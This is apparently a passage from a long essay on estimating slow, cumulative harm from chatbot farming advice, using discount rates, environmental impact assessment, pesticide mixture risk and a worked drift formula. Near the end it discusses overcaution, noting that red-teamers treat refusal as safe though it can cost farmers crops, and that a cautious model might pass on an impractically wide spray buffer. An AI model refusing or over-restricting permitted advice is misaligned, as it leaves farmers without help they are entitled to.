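In September the government announced a cut in the headline rate to 3%, which it confirmed in the autumn Budget. Ministers accepted 15 of the 23 recommendations in full and five in part, and promised to review the rate every five years (University of York, 2026). The cut changed the stated cost of Britain's agreement to pay Mauritius over the Chagos Islands for 99 years. In UK Parliament's *Chagos Islands* (2026), a minister explains that the payments are still £101 million a year in today's money and only their present value has changed. Similarly, a new discount rate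 doesn't change the number of people who fall ill from a well.

In 2023, the United States lowered the default discount rate in Circular A-4, the guidance that federal agencies follow when they weigh the costs and benefits of regulations. The 2003 version used two rates. American Action Forum's *Comments for the Record* explains that 3% stood for society's time preference and 7% for the average pre-tax return on private capital. According to Xie's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, proposed a default of 1.7% in April 2023 and raised it to 2% in the final version that November. A rule preventing illness 50 years from now looks about eleven times as valuable at 2% as at 7%.

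In 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14192 told OMB to revoke the new version of Circular A-4 and bring back the 2003 version. EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* describes this as undoing evidence-based work all at once, and reports an objection that it conflicts with the Regulatory Right-to-Know Act. There is still an economic case for some revision. *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (Cordes, 2026), which contains comments written as one of OMB's eight peer reviewers, supports revising the circular, with caveats. OMB (2026) issued new discount rates in March, but they apply to decisions such as whether to lease or buy a building, not to regulations.

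A company testing a chatbot doesn't have to follow any of these rules, but if it borrows an official rate, it should at least know what the rate is based on. The American 7% is a return on capital, and there is no reason to discount a child's future illness at the rate companies earn profits.

### Counting each reason once

A developer estimating the harm from the tank advice has four possible reasons to count later harm less: it is late, the victims may be richer, it may not happen, and somebody may find a remedy first. Each belongs in a different place:

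| Reason | Where it enters |
|---|---|
| Lateness itself | A stated rate of pure time preference, which may be zero |
| Richer victims | Only in losses measured in money, using the growth expected where the victims live |
| Uncertainty | The probability of each possible amount of harm |
| Chance of a remedy | The probability that it arrives in time, and the share of the harm it would prevent |

People often treat uncertainty as a reason to count later harm less, but it can also be a reason to count it more. If a tester's best guess is that 1,000 people will drink from a well, but there is a one-in-ten chance that a new housing estate will bring the number to 20,000, the expected number is 2,900. Remedies also have costs. A filter may prevent the illness, but somebody has to pay for it and replace it.

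Reducing an estimate for one of these reasons and then applying a discount rate that includes the same reason counts it twice. Suppose the tank advice will cause a loss of 100 DALYs in 50 years unless somebody finds a cheap way to clean the water, and there is a 1% chance of that each year. The chance that nobody has found one after 50 years is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, so the expected loss is 61 DALYs. If the tester then adds 1% to the discount rate because "something may turn up", the figure drops to 37, which is 24 DALYs too low.

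Using a whole official discount rate makes this worse. A flat 3.5% rate reduces the 61 DALYs to 11. Two percentage points of that rate were for growing wealth, which has no bearing on the value of a year of healthy life. Another point was for catastrophic risk, and Freeman and Groom complain that it mixed the risks of human extinction, individual death and obsolescence in unspecified amounts. A tester who had already allowed for a remedy could not tell how much of that point to subtract to avoid counting the remedy twice.

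Including risk in the discount rate isn't always double counting, though. Freeman and Groom's own rate includes 1% for risk, even though it applies to benefits that analysts have already multiplied by their probability. They include it because most projects pay off best when society is prosperous and needs the benefits least. For projects that help most in a disaster, such as preparing for a pandemic, they subtract 0.5 points instead. A polluted well probably does the most damage when families are too poor to buy other water, so if this adjustment belongs in the estimate at all, it may well make the later harm count for more. If a tester has already replaced an uncertain loss with its "certainty equivalent", the certain loss that would be just as bad, then that figure includes the adjustment, and changing the rate as well would count it twice.

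Published figures can also include discounting that isn't obvious. The DALYs for a disease in an older burden study may already be discounted by 3% a year from the date of death. A tester who discounts them again from that date would count the same delay twice, but could still discount for the separate delay between the rinsing and the death without double counting.

Freeman and Groom want officials assessing projects that span generations to publish the undiscounted costs and benefits for each period, so that people can argue about fairness separately. A safety test could similarly list the expected DALYs for each decade after the advice. Someone who thinks later harm should count for less can then discount the figures at 0.5% or 2%, and someone who agrees with Ramsey can add them up as they are.

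## How environmental regulators assess cumulative effects

Environmental regulators have been trying to predict slow damage for more than fifty years. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which took effect in the United States in 1970, required federal agencies to describe the likely environmental effects of a major project before approving it. Many other countries adopted versions of this procedure, which is called environmental impact assessment. Part of it covers cumulative effects, the combined effects of one action and all other past, present and foreseeable actions on the same lake, species or town. The methods for assessing cumulative effects suit the problem of the farmer's well better than a failure rate does, but assessors have often applied them badly.

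### A trout farm above a lake

Suppose a company wants to raise 12 tonnes of trout a year in ponds beside a British stream. Fish waste and uneaten feed contain phosphorus, which helps algae grow in the lake downstream.

The first step, screening, determines whether the project needs an assessment. *Same Space, Different Standards* (Hague et al., 2022) explains that a British fish farm may need one if it will produce more than 10 tonnes a year and the authority thinks significant effects are likely. The next step, scoping, determines which effects to study, over what area and for how long. The assessors here would study phosphorus in the lake and could reasonably ignore the noise of one delivery van a week.

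Next they need a baseline against which to measure any change. They find that fields and septic tanks already put 930 kilograms of phosphorus into the lake each year. They predict that each tonne of trout will add 7 kilograms, or 84 in all. Then somebody has to judge whether this 9% rise is significant, and an assessor could fairly call it minor.

The assessors also compare alternatives, such as a smaller farm, another site or no farm. They then propose mitigation, which here might be a settling pond and feed with less phosphorus. Once the farm opens, follow-up measurements should show whether the predictions were right.

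A cumulative assessment would also consider that algae will take over the lake if it receives more than 1,000 kilograms a year, and that a housing estate with planning permission will contribute 40. The total with the trout farm is 1,054 kilograms, so the farm's "minor" 84 kilograms will help push the lake over that limit. If mitigation cuts the farm's share to 28, the total is 998, which leaves only 2 kilograms for later applicants.

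### Starting from the lake

The White House Council on Environmental Quality advises the president and federal agencies on the National Environmental Policy Act. Its 1978 regulations defined cumulative effects and required agencies to count other people's actions as well as their own. The International Association for Impact Assessment quotes the sentence that best fits the farmer's well, which describes "individually minor but collectively significant actions taking place over time".

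Agencies struggled to apply the definition, so the Council published a handbook, *Considering Cumulative Effects Under the National Environmental Policy Act* (1997). It uses William Odum's phrase "the tyranny of small decisions" and reports that more than 400 government agencies may make decisions affecting a single mile of the San Francisco Bay delta.

The handbook's main advice is to begin with the lake and ask how much more it can take. An assessor hired for the trout farm would naturally begin with the farm and ask what comes out of it. Several other recommendations follow from starting with the lake. The study area should be the land that drains into the lake, even if it crosses a county boundary. The study should last as long as the damage does, which may be far longer than the project. It should also concentrate on the few effects that matter, because a long list of trivial ones doesn't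 help anyone make a decision.

The handbook also warns that effects don't always add up. Farms, households and factories that pump from the same aquifer each lower it by what they take. But when one factory releases nutrients into a river and another releases hot water, the resulting algae can deplete the oxygen more than the two discharges would have separately.

Canadian assessors call the thing at risk a "valued ecosystem component", such as a fish population or a source of drinking water. In 2006, Peter Duinker and Lorne Greig gave an example of why an assessment has to start with it. Suppose the fish in a stream are fine until people take more than 70% of the water. One project takes 40% and another takes 35%. Each would be harmless alone, but together they take 75% and the fish die. An assessor who leaves out of the analysis any project that does no harm by itself will approve both.

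A judge who passes every chatbot answer below a certain level of harm makes the same mistake.

### Staying under the threshold

Screening thresholds give developers a reason to split projects. The trout company could avoid the 10-tonne threshold by applying for two farms of 6 tonnes each. The American regulations dealt with this by making agencies assess "connected actions" together. In the handbook's example, an airport that lengthens its runway to bring in more passengers must also count the bigger terminal and new roads those passengers will need.

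Thresholds can fail when nobody is trying to get round them. Ireland used to require an assessment for peat extraction only if it covered at least 50 hectares. In *Commission v Ireland* (1999), the European Court of Justice noted that no peat project had ever been assessed, although machines had greatly intensified small-scale digging and valuable bogs were disappearing. The court ruled that Ireland couldn't set thresholds by size alone while ignoring the projects' locations and combined effects. Most of the diggers were presumably just working their own patch of bog. Similarly, each of a million answers about rinsing tanks is too small to examine, and nobody has split them up on purpose.

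Small projects also tend to get the least detailed assessments. In a typical year in the 1990s, American agencies wrote about 45,000 short environmental assessments and about 450 full impact statements. The Council on Environmental Quality cites a study of 89 short assessments from 1992. Only 35 of them mentioned cumulative effects, and nearly half of those 35 gave no evidence for their conclusions.

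### Several pesticides in one glass

A person may swallow several similar pesticides, each in a dose that looks safe on its own. The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 required the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to consider the combined effects of pesticides that share a "common mechanism of toxicity", meaning that they harm the body in the same way.

Suppose a neighbour's well contains three such pesticides (the numbers are invented):

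| Pesticide | Swallowed per day (micrograms) | Safe limit if alone (micrograms) | Share of limit | Potency compared with A | Equivalent amount of A (micrograms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 10 | 0.4 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 15 | 50 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 3 |
| C | 0.8 | 2 | 0.4 | 5 | 4 |
| Together | | | 1.1 | | 11 |

Every pesticide is well below its own limit. The hazard index adds up each dose as a fraction of its limit, and the total here is 1.1, so the mixture fails because it is above 1. Relative potency factors instead convert each dose into the amount of A that would do as much harm. By this method, the neighbour is in effect swallowing 11 micrograms of A, which is over the limit of 10. The two methods agree here because I set each limit in inverse proportion to potency. Real limits often include different safety margins, so the methods can disagree.

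In *Something from "Nothing"* (2002), Elisabete Silva, Nissanka Rajapakse and Andreas Kortenkamp mixed eight chemicals that weakly imitate the hormone oestrogen. Each chemical was too dilute to have a detectable effect on engineered yeast cells on its own, but the mixture had a clear effect.

EPA finished its cumulative assessment of the organophosphate insecticides in 2006, ten years after the Food Quality Protection Act passed. It chose one of them, methamidophos, as the reference chemical and rated the others against it by how strongly they blocked an enzyme in rats' brains. It then added up people's exposure from food, drinking water and use around the home. The assessment started from the person rather than the product, and it worked for a large group of chemicals that farmers were already using.

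When EPA assesses the cumulative risk of pesticides, it adds up only chemicals with a common mechanism. It assessed the organophosphates and a related group, the N-methyl carbamates, separately, although both block the same enzyme. To keep insects from becoming resistant, farmers are usually told to switch between chemicals that work in different ways. The more closely they follow that advice, the more likely their wells are to contain a mixture whose combined risk nobody has assessed.

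### Checking the predictions

Very few people go back to check whether an impact assessment was right. The best-known early audit is Ralf Buckley's 1991 study of Australian impact statements. Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Who's Assessing the Assessments* reports that Buckley reviewed 181 statements and found their predictions less than 50% accurate.

A later British audit seems more encouraging. In *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects*, Wood, Dipper and Jones (2000) used site visits, interviews and documents to review 865 predictions for 28 projects. They could check 488 of the predictions and judged 383 of those (79%) accurate or nearly so. They found only six impacts that nobody had predicted.

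The two results are less contradictory than they look. Buckley measured how close the predicted sizes of impacts came to the real ones, which is a harder test than whether a prediction was roughly right. The British figure also leaves out 377 predictions that nobody could check, because data were missing, the wording was vague or the time hadn't come. With those included, the audit confirmed 44% of the predictions. Predictions of slow harms are especially likely to be among the unconfirmed ones. The audit found only six surprises, but an auditor can find only surprises that have already happened and been noticed, so an audit of Bangladesh's tube wells in 1980 would have found no arsenic problem.

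Predictions of benefits can be wrong too. *Years late and millions short* (Collard, Dempsey and colleagues, 2023) compared the promised and actual economic benefits of coal mines in British Columbia, and found that the benefits came later and were smaller than promised.

### Two decades of complaints

Assessments of cumulative effects have a worse record than assessments of ordinary impacts. Duinker and Greig concluded in 2006 that the Canadian practice was doing more harm than good, because the public could wrongly believe that somebody was protecting the rivers and caribou. Their central complaint was that the work fell to companies seeking approval for a single project. Such a company has no reason to care what the next company will do, and often can't find out, so its consultants write a normal assessment and add a token chapter on cumulative effects. They wanted governments to assess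 whole regions instead, and to give the results to anyone proposing a project there.

They drew on their own experience rather than reviewing a sample of assessments. But Sinclair, Doelle and Duinker (2016) still complained in *Looking Up, Down and Sideways* that understanding was weak and progress slow, and later reviews by others have found much the same.

In *Scientific shortcomings in environmental impact statements internationally*, Singh, Lerner and colleagues (2020) reviewed recent impact statements from seven countries. The typical statement reported two significant impacts from the project itself and no significant cumulative ones. The methods suggest that significant impacts were missed, though the low counts could also mean that bad projects get dropped early. All the statements relied mainly on professional judgement to decide what was significant, and 69% didn't clearly explain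 their criteria. The statements that judged significance both before and after mitigation listed 447 significant impacts with some mitigation attached, and classed 425 of them as no longer significant after mitigation. No statement in the full sample assessed both how well its mitigation would work and how uncertain that was, and none proposed extra mitigation for cumulative impacts.

The statements also covered too short a period. Acidic water can drain from a mine for decades or centuries after it closes, but of nine statements for mines with this risk, eight covered at most a few years after closure.

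Hague and colleagues scored 93 British assessments of cumulative effects on whales, dolphins and seals, and rated 75% of them weak or very weak. In 71%, the assessors judged significance by professional opinion alone, and in 63% they didn't state the period covered. Assessors sometimes left out a source of disturbance because it seemed insignificant by itself, the same reasoning that leads to the fish dying in Duinker and Greig's stream. The assessments for the seven fish farms scored worst, with an average of about a sixth of a page on cumulative effects.

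Large offshore wind farms did much better, with an average of 24 pages and the only four assessments rated very strong. Wind, wave and tidal projects also improved between 2009 and 2019, while fish farms and oil fields didn't. Hague and colleagues suggest that newer industries faced more pressure and worked together on guidelines. Regulators may also ask less of small projects, so a fish farm with a low score may have done all the law required. That is reasonable for one fish farm, but it means the places with the most small projects get the least scrutiny.

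The method can work when an industry takes it seriously, but the result is usually a short chapter of opinion at the end of a long report.

### The American retreat

The United States, which invented the procedure, has recently cut it back. In May 2025, the Supreme Court decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a case about an 88-mile railway to carry oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. A lower court had said that the agency approving the railway should also have examined the extra drilling and refining it would lead to. The Supreme Court disagreed, 8–0. ELR's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025) summarises the ruling as holding that judges must defer substantially to agencies and that NEPA doesn't require an agency to consider projects separate from its own in time and place. Three of the eight justices reached the same result for different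 reasons, as Mondaq's *Supreme Court Limits Scope of Environmental Review Under NEPA* notes.

The decision leaves regulators more room to consider slow harm than cumulative harm. The court accepted that a project's own effects can count even if they appear later or far away, and gave the example of run-off that affects fish many miles downriver. Pesticide that takes thirty years to reach a well would presumably qualify. But regulators can now more easily leave out what neighbouring farms will add to the same well.

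An interim rule removed all of the Council on Environmental Quality's regulations for implementing the National Environmental Policy Act in April 2025, and *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) made this final on 8 January. The Council argues that its power to bind other agencies came from an order by President Carter, which President Trump has revoked. The first Trump administration's rules had already removed the definition of cumulative effects in 2020, and President Biden's Council restored it in 2022.

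NEPA still requires agencies to consider reasonably foreseeable effects. Under the Council's guidance of February 2025, such effects count whether or not they are called cumulative. But no common rule now requires agencies to look for cumulative effects, and each agency follows its own procedures, which the law firm Pillsbury describes as the main framework. Other countries have kept the requirement. In *Guiding Elements for Strengthening Cumulative Impact Assessment Regulations for Offshore Wind Energy*, Dibo, Siqueira-Gay and colleagues (2025) describe it in British, Dutch and Canadian law, and credit the American regulations of 1978 with inspiring similar rules abroad.

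Supporters of the change raise a reasonable concern about delay. The Supreme Court complained that agencies were writing ever longer statements because they feared lawsuits, and a long statement can still be useless. But in Hague and colleagues' sample, longer assessments were usually better, partly because they came from bigger projects.

### What testers could borrow

The regulators' starting point is the most useful part of their method for red teams to borrow. A red team begins with a model and asks what harmful things it might write. A team that began with the groundwater under a farming district would ask how much pesticide the water can take, how much already gets there, and which advice would add to it. That team would come early to the answer about the yard tap, although the answer looks harmless when read.

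A tester would also need a baseline. A fixed one, such as what farmers did before they had a chatbot, would be safer than the obvious choice, the previous version of the model. If each new version leads farmers to use 2% more pesticide than the last, no single release looks alarming, but after ten of them farmers are using 22% more. It would also be safer to track the state of the water separately, because a model could give better advice than the local pesticide dealer and still add pesticide to a well that can't take any more.

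The record on significance suggests that a developer should publish its criteria before it sees any results. Otherwise it will be tempted to dismiss whatever it finds as minor. Assessors also mostly assumed that mitigation would work. A test that passes a harmful plan because it comes with a warning relies on a similar assumption, that farmers will act on the warning. The developer should have to show that people do.

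Impact assessment also compares alternatives, including doing nothing. For the question about aphids, the alternatives might be recommending spraying every ten days, recommending counting the insects first and spraying only if there are enough to damage the crop, or declining to answer. Red-teamers often treat declining as safe by definition. An assessor would also have to predict the effects of refusing, because a farmer who gets no answer will do something else.

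Finally, the predictions have to be testable, and somebody has to check them. A forecast of cancers in 2060 can't be checked in time to be useful, but a developer could predict that a corrected answer will reduce the number of sprays per season in one district by a tenth, and find out within a year. This would test only the first step from advice to illness, which is the effect of the advice on spraying.

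### An answer has no site

The comparison with a trout farm is imperfect in several ways. A trout farm is in one place, so an assessor can visit the lake and measure the phosphorus. The same AI answer about a spray tank may reach one farm on thick clay and another on sand above a shallow well. Pesticide regulators have faced this difficulty for decades, because a pesticide is also used in many places. EPA has often estimated how much of a pesticide will reach drinking water by modelling a standard reservoir, based on a small lake at Shipman, Illinois. This method is crude, but it allows EPA to test every product the same way.

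A trout farm needs a permit. NEPA makes the agency wait for the assessment before deciding, though it doesn't dictate the decision, and opponents can use the delay to ask questions. In most places, nobody has to approve a chatbot's farming advice before farmers see it. The developer can also change the model a month after it is assessed, and the assessment then no longer describes the model in use.

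No single company is responsible for the well. One chatbot might account for 40% of what the aquifer can bear and a rival for 35%, with the rest coming from dealers, labels and habit. Neither company can see the other's conversations. Project assessments in Canada failed because of the same problem, and Duinker and Greig's solution, regional assessments by governments, makes sense here too. A developer could reasonably be asked to report how often its chatbot gives certain advice, but not to work out the condition of every aquifer in Kenya.

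### Impact assessments for algorithms

Several scholars and governments have applied impact assessment to software, mostly to address unfair decisions. In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), the law professor Andrew Selbst distinguishes two purposes. An assessment can make a company think about harm early enough to prevent it, or it can give regulators a written record to learn from. Selbst expects companies to undermine the first purpose, because only they have the necessary information, and they want to make money and avoid being sued. The second can be achieved even if companies comply only partly. Environmental experience fits this quite well. Companies have mostly written the assessments that got their projects approved, but auditors later used the documents to count how many predictions came true.

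*Assembling Accountability* (2021), by Emanuel Moss, Elizabeth Anne Watkins and colleagues at the research institute Data & Society, warns that an "impact" is only a stand-in for a harm. Somebody chooses what to measure, and people whose injuries don't show up in that measurement have no way to hold anyone to account. The attack success rate, for example, measures what a model writes, not what happens to the neighbours who drink the water. Moss and colleagues therefore want the people affected to help decide what counts. That is hard to do for a well, because some of those people are children or not yet born.

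Official schemes for assessing automated systems have started to include parts of this approach. Canada's federal departments must complete a questionnaire before they automate decisions about people or businesses. The questionnaire sorts systems into four levels, based partly on their effects on the health of communities and the sustainability of ecosystems. Brief, reversible effects belong in the lowest level and irreversible, perpetual ones in the highest, so a slow harm can be rated among the most serious. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires some users of high-risk systems to state how long and how often they will use them and which groups of people the systems may affect. ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard published in 2025, gives any organisation guidance on assessing a system's effects on individuals, groups and societies.

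A chatbot that advises farmers would normally fall outside the Canadian and European requirements, and the standard is voluntary. All three also assess one system at a time, as the Canadian project assessments did with mines and power stations.

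## Building a test that estimates slow harm

Most of what a developer needs to estimate the damage from farming advice already exists. Farm advisory services collect real questions, regulators model where pesticides go, and environmental scientists estimate how much harm each kilogram released causes. Nobody appears to have combined these into a test of a language model.

Such a test would start with questions from ordinary users. Agronomists and toxicologists would write guides for scoring the answers, and the tester would compare each answer with what the user would have done without it. The tester would then estimate the harm per person from the difference, multiply it by the number of people who get and follow similar advice, and report the total as a range.

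| Part of the test | What exists | What is still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Farmers' questions, grouped and counted | Details of the soil, wells and streams around each farm |
| Scoring guides | Agronomists' checks of facts and doses | Checks by toxicologists and groundwater specialists |
| Comparison | Control groups in experiments with chatbots | Records of what farmers would have done without the answer |
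| Harm per kilogram | Estimates for thousands of chemicals | Estimates that cover private wells |
| Use | Pesticide statistics and samples of conversations | Counts of each kind of farming advice from general chatbots |
| Range | Standard ways of combining uncertainties | A published range for one chatbot's advice |

### Questions with a place attached

Digital Green's collection is a good starting point. Singh and colleagues drew 110,723 separate facts from its 11,966 corrected answers. Two reviewers independently score one in every five answers, and disagreements of more than one point on a five-point scale go to a senior agronomist. One in every ten items in the reviewers' queue is an answer they have already scored, which shows whether their standards have drifted.

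The same team looked for contradictions between models and experts on 200 questions about pesticides. The rate was 3.2% for ordinary models and 1.4% for fine-tuned ones, or about six contradictions versus three, a difference that could be due to chance. A sample of 200 is also too small to reliably find rarer mistakes. If one answer in 1,000 contained a serious error, the test would have an 82% chance of missing it, yet an adviser that handled 1.5 million questions would give about 1,500 answers with such an error.

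A farmer who asks a model about aphids may not mention the stream beside the field. The tester could pair each question with a real place, using maps to find the soil type, groundwater depth and distance to the nearest stream. The model would see only the question. If it asked about water nearby, software playing the farmer would answer from the map. The tester could repeat the question for many places and average the harm across them, since the same answer may do no damage on one farm and a lot on another.

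The scoring guide should have the judge record specific details of an answer instead of rating how harmful it seems. For a question about spraying, these would include the product, the dose, the number of sprays, the distance from water and the place where the farmer rinses the tank. A separate calculation can then estimate the harm from these details.

Experts can apply a detailed guide consistently. In *AgriGym* (2026), a test of AI agents that advise farmers, two agricultural experts separately scored the same 40 records of the agents' work, and their scores correlated at 0.91 and 0.87 on the two measures compared. General ratings of quality are less useful. In *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (2026), agronomists rated several models' answers very highly, with no statistically significant differences between models. A language model acting as judge gave similar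 marks. A guide for slow harm therefore has to direct experts to something more specific than whether the advice is good.

### What the farmer would have done otherwise

An answer does no extra harm if the farmer would have done the same thing anyway. Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reality Check* that benchmarks' biggest weakness is that they can't account for how people interpret and act on a model's output. They recommend field testing, in which evaluators watch people use a system as they normally would. Kpodo (2026) makes a similar case in *Beyond the model* about farm advice, where ease of use and trust determine whether a farmer uses the service at all.

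A tester could ask a sample of farmers what they plan to do before showing them the answer, then call them at the end of the season to ask what they did. People don't always carry out their plans, so a control group that gets no answer, or gets it later, would give better evidence. Either method also shows how many farmers follow the advice.

The estimate of harm is then

H = N × a × m × c

*N* is the number of similar answers the model gives, *a* is the share that farmers act on, *m* is how many more kilograms of a substance each of those farmers releases than they otherwise would have, and *c* is the harm per kilogram. If the advice is better than the farmer's usual practice, *m* is negative and *H* is a benefit.

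### Harm per kilogram

The best-known source for c is USEtox, a model that scientists built for life-cycle assessment, the practice of adding up a product's environmental effects from raw materials to waste. Rosenbaum, Bachmann and colleagues (2008), in *USEtox*, explain how it produces a "characterisation factor", the harm done by each kilogram of a chemical released:

characterisation factor = fate × exposure × effect

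For human health, the fate factor reflects how long the chemical stays in air, water or soil, in days. The exposure factor is the fraction of it that people take in each day, and the effect factor is the number of cases of disease per kilogram taken in. Multiplying the three cancels the days and gives cases per kilogram released. For benzo[a]pyrene, a pollutant found in soot, the product is 0.0000126 cases per kilogram released into fresh water, so a release of about 79 tonnes would cause one expected case.

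The effect factor usually comes from data on laboratory animals. The modellers estimate the lifetime daily dose that would make half of people ill and draw a straight line from there down to zero. USEtox therefore assumes that even very low doses do some harm, which is disputed. A tester who thinks doses below some threshold are harmless would need a different c.

Harm to life in rivers and lakes has its own unit. One unit means that a chemical affects all the species in a cubic metre of water for one day, or a tenth of the species in ten cubic metres.

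USEtox began as an attempt to find out why seven earlier models disagreed. Their developers ran them on the same 45 chemicals and got results that differed by a factor of up to ten trillion. After removing unintended differences, they estimated that USEtox was precise to within a factor of 100 to 1,000 for human health and 10 to 100 for freshwater life. Those figures cover only differences between models, and errors in the data about each chemical add to the uncertainty. Aggarwal and Peters recalculated freshwater factors for 244 substances, chosen because they persist and travel easily in water, and found discrepancies for all 107 that were already in the USEtox database.

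A USEtox factor that could be a hundred times too high is still useful, because the most and least harmful chemicals differ by about 12 orders of magnitude. Rosenbaum and colleagues recommend using the factors to pick the 10 to 30 most important substances from a list of hundreds. They warn that substances contributing 1%, 5% and 90% of a total score are "essentially equal". A developer could safely use USEtox to decide which pesticides to examine, but not to claim that an answer about one product does twice as much harm as an answer about another.

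The 2008 version counts drinking water from rivers and lakes but not from wells, which matters for the farmer's neighbours. It adds up all future exposure without recording when it happens, so a tester who wants to discount later harm needs a separate model of the timing. Where there is no toxicology data, it sets the effect on people to zero.

AgriFood, a Swedish research centre, has combined USEtox with an emissions model and Swedish data on pesticide use to estimate harm to freshwater life. This work covers much of the formula, applied to a whole country's farming. A developer would have to replace total pesticide use with the extra use that its model's answers cause.

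### Denmark's simpler index

Denmark uses an easier method to decide how heavily to tax each pesticide. Its Pesticide Load Indicator scores a product on its behavior in the environment, its toxicity to wildlife and its danger to people. Officials multiply the score by the amount used or sold to estimate the total load. According to *The Agricultural Pesticide Load in Denmark 2007-2010*, the figures can also help farmers choose between products.

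Vandevoorde, Kudsk and colleagues (2025), in *Five methodological updates of the Danish Pesticide Load Indicator*, want to adapt the index for the whole European Union. They object that it scores missing data as harmless, as USEtox does for harm to people. It also divides each measurement by that of the worst authorised product, so a pesticide's score can rise merely because regulators ban the worst one. They also object that the index uses outdated measures, sets its weights by political negotiation, and bases its health scores on product labels but its other scores on the properties of the active ingredient.

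Their version has 20 measures and fixed thresholds, and gives a third of the weight each to behaviour in the environment, effects on wildlife and effects on people. If it were used to set taxes, missing data would count as a high hazard, which would give manufacturers a reason to supply the data. These changes are sensible, although the equal split into thirds is also a choice that needs justifying.

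A developer could use the index as a quick first check on whether a new model recommends more hazardous products than the old one. The index could not be used to evaluate advice on how to spray, because the score ignores the equipment, the weather and the distance to water.

### Spraying beside a stream

To see how the formula works, take a cereal farmer who asks how to spray cypermethrin, an insecticide that is highly toxic to life in water. EFSA's *Statement on risk mitigation measures on cypermethrin* (2019) gives a dose of 25 grams per hectare and a formula for spray drift. EFSA is the European Union's food safety agency. At a distance of d metres, the drift that lands, as a percentage of the dose on the field, is roughly

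2.77 ÷ d^0.98

In this example the field runs along 200 metres of a stream one metre wide. If the farmer sprayed the stream as heavily as the field, 500 milligrams would land in it. Assume that without advice farmers stop spraying five metres from the bank. One answer tells them to spray to within a metre of the water, and another tells them to leave a 20-metre strip unsprayed:

| Distance from stream | Drift | Insecticide in the stream | Extra compared with 5 metres |
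|---|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | 2.77% | 13.9 mg | +11.0 mg |
| 5 metres | 0.57% | 2.9 mg | 0 |
| 20 metres | 0.15% | 0.7 mg | −2.1 mg |

Suppose the model gives 10,000 such answers to farmers with fields like this one, and 30% of them follow the advice. Without the strip, 3,000 farmers put an extra 33 grams of insecticide into streams. If c is 100 million units of freshwater harm per kilogram, an assumed figure, then

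H = 10,000 × 0.3 × 0.000011 × 100,000,000 = 3.3 million units

With the strip, H is about −0.6 million, which is a small benefit.

For sprays outside autumn, EFSA treats a concentration of 0.0038 micrograms per litre as low-risk for aquatic life. Thirty-three grams, about two tablespoons of liquid, would bring 8.7 billion litres of clean water up to that limit if evenly mixed. That is enough water to fill about 3,500 Olympic swimming pools.

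#### Which input matters most

Each input has its own uncertainty. The ranges below are assumptions, except that the one for c is the most favourable figure from Rosenbaum and colleagues:

| Input | Central value | Could be wrong by a factor of | Share of the uncertainty in H |
|---|---|---|---|
| N, similar answers | 10,000 | 1.2 | under 1% |
| a, share acted on | 30% | 3 | 16% |
| m, extra insecticide | 11 mg | 3 | 16% |
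| c, harm per kilogram | 100 million | 10 | 68% |

Because the inputs multiply, the tester takes the logarithm of each input's error factor, squares it, adds the squares and takes the square root. If the errors are independent, H could be wrong by a factor of about 16, giving a range of 0.2 million to 53 million units. If c could be wrong by a factor of 100, it accounts for 90% of the uncertainty and the range widens to between 25,000 and 430 million units.

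Yet the answer without the strip is worse whatever c is, because both answers concern the same insecticide in the same stream. The gap is 13.1 milligrams per farm even if the assumption about farmers' usual practice is wrong, as long as the same share of farmers follows each answer. A developer needs c only to compare this advice with advice about a different chemical or a different kind of harm.

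The main uncertainty in choosing between the answers is how much the strip reduces the insecticide reaching the water. Another EFSA document, *Scientific Opinion addressing the state of the science on risk assessment*, states that drift depends mainly on droplet size, wind, the crop and the height of the sprayer. *Monitoring and risk analysis of residual pesticides drifted by unmanned aerial spraying* reports that distance reduced drift from aerial spraying by anywhere from 0 to 100%. The example also leaves out run-off, which a strip of grass can filter. Klein, Klein and colleagues (2023), in *Risk mitigation measures for pesticide runoff*, pooled earlier experiments and confirmed that such strips work, but found that width alone doesn't predict how well. They recommend simulating how water soaks in and soil settles in each strip.

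A judge that used the limit as a pass mark would fail both answers, although one puts 19 times as much insecticide into the water as the other. In EFSA's simulations of cereal fields, every ditch and stream still exceeded the limit with a 20-metre strip, by a factor of about 2.4 to 3.4.

### Crops lost to caution

Farmers lose part of their crop when they leave strips unsprayed. Kudsk, Jørgensen and Ørum (2018) note in *Pesticide Load*, which describes the Danish index, that pesticides prevent yield losses that could threaten food supplies. A test that counts only pollution would reward a model for telling farmers never to spray.

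Suppose cereals lose half a tonne per hectare where the farmer doesn't spray. For the same 3,000 farmers, compared with stopping five metres from the stream, the results are:

| Advice | Change in insecticide reaching streams | Change in harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Spray to within 1 metre | +33 grams | +120 tonnes |
| Leave 20 metres unsprayed | −6 grams | −450 tonnes |
| Leave 133 metres unsprayed | −8 grams | −3,840 tonnes |
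| Leave 5 metres and use nozzles that cut drift by 75% | −6 grams | 0 |

The nozzles protect the stream as well as the 20-metre strip does, without reducing the grain harvest, assuming they kill the pests equally well. A tester who recorded only whether the answer mentioned a strip would miss this. Farmers are also more likely to follow advice that costs them less, so *a* should probably be higher for the nozzles, although the nozzles themselves cost money.

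The 133-metre strip comes from EFSA's calculation for a sensitive predatory mite that lives beside fields, so the table leaves out the strip's main benefit. EFSA calls the calculation conservative, but a cautious model could easily repeat such a figure to a farmer whose whole field is 100 metres wide.

The estimate should also include the harms and benefits of refusing to answer. If farmers do what they would have done anyway, the refusal adds no harm, but the benefit of recommending better nozzles is lost. If some of them lose their crop because they can't find advice elsewhere, the tester should count that loss.

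The results should keep grams and tonnes in separate columns, because combining them requires a judgement about how much each matters. Half a tonne of grain is a minor loss to a large European farm, but it may be most of what a smallholder's family eats in a year.

### When every farm gets the same advice

The formula assumes that 10,000 farms do 10,000 times as much harm as one. This is wrong when the harm to one farm depends on what the others do, as with pest resistance. A few insects in a large population may survive an insecticide because of their genes. Each spraying kills the other insects and leaves the survivors to breed.

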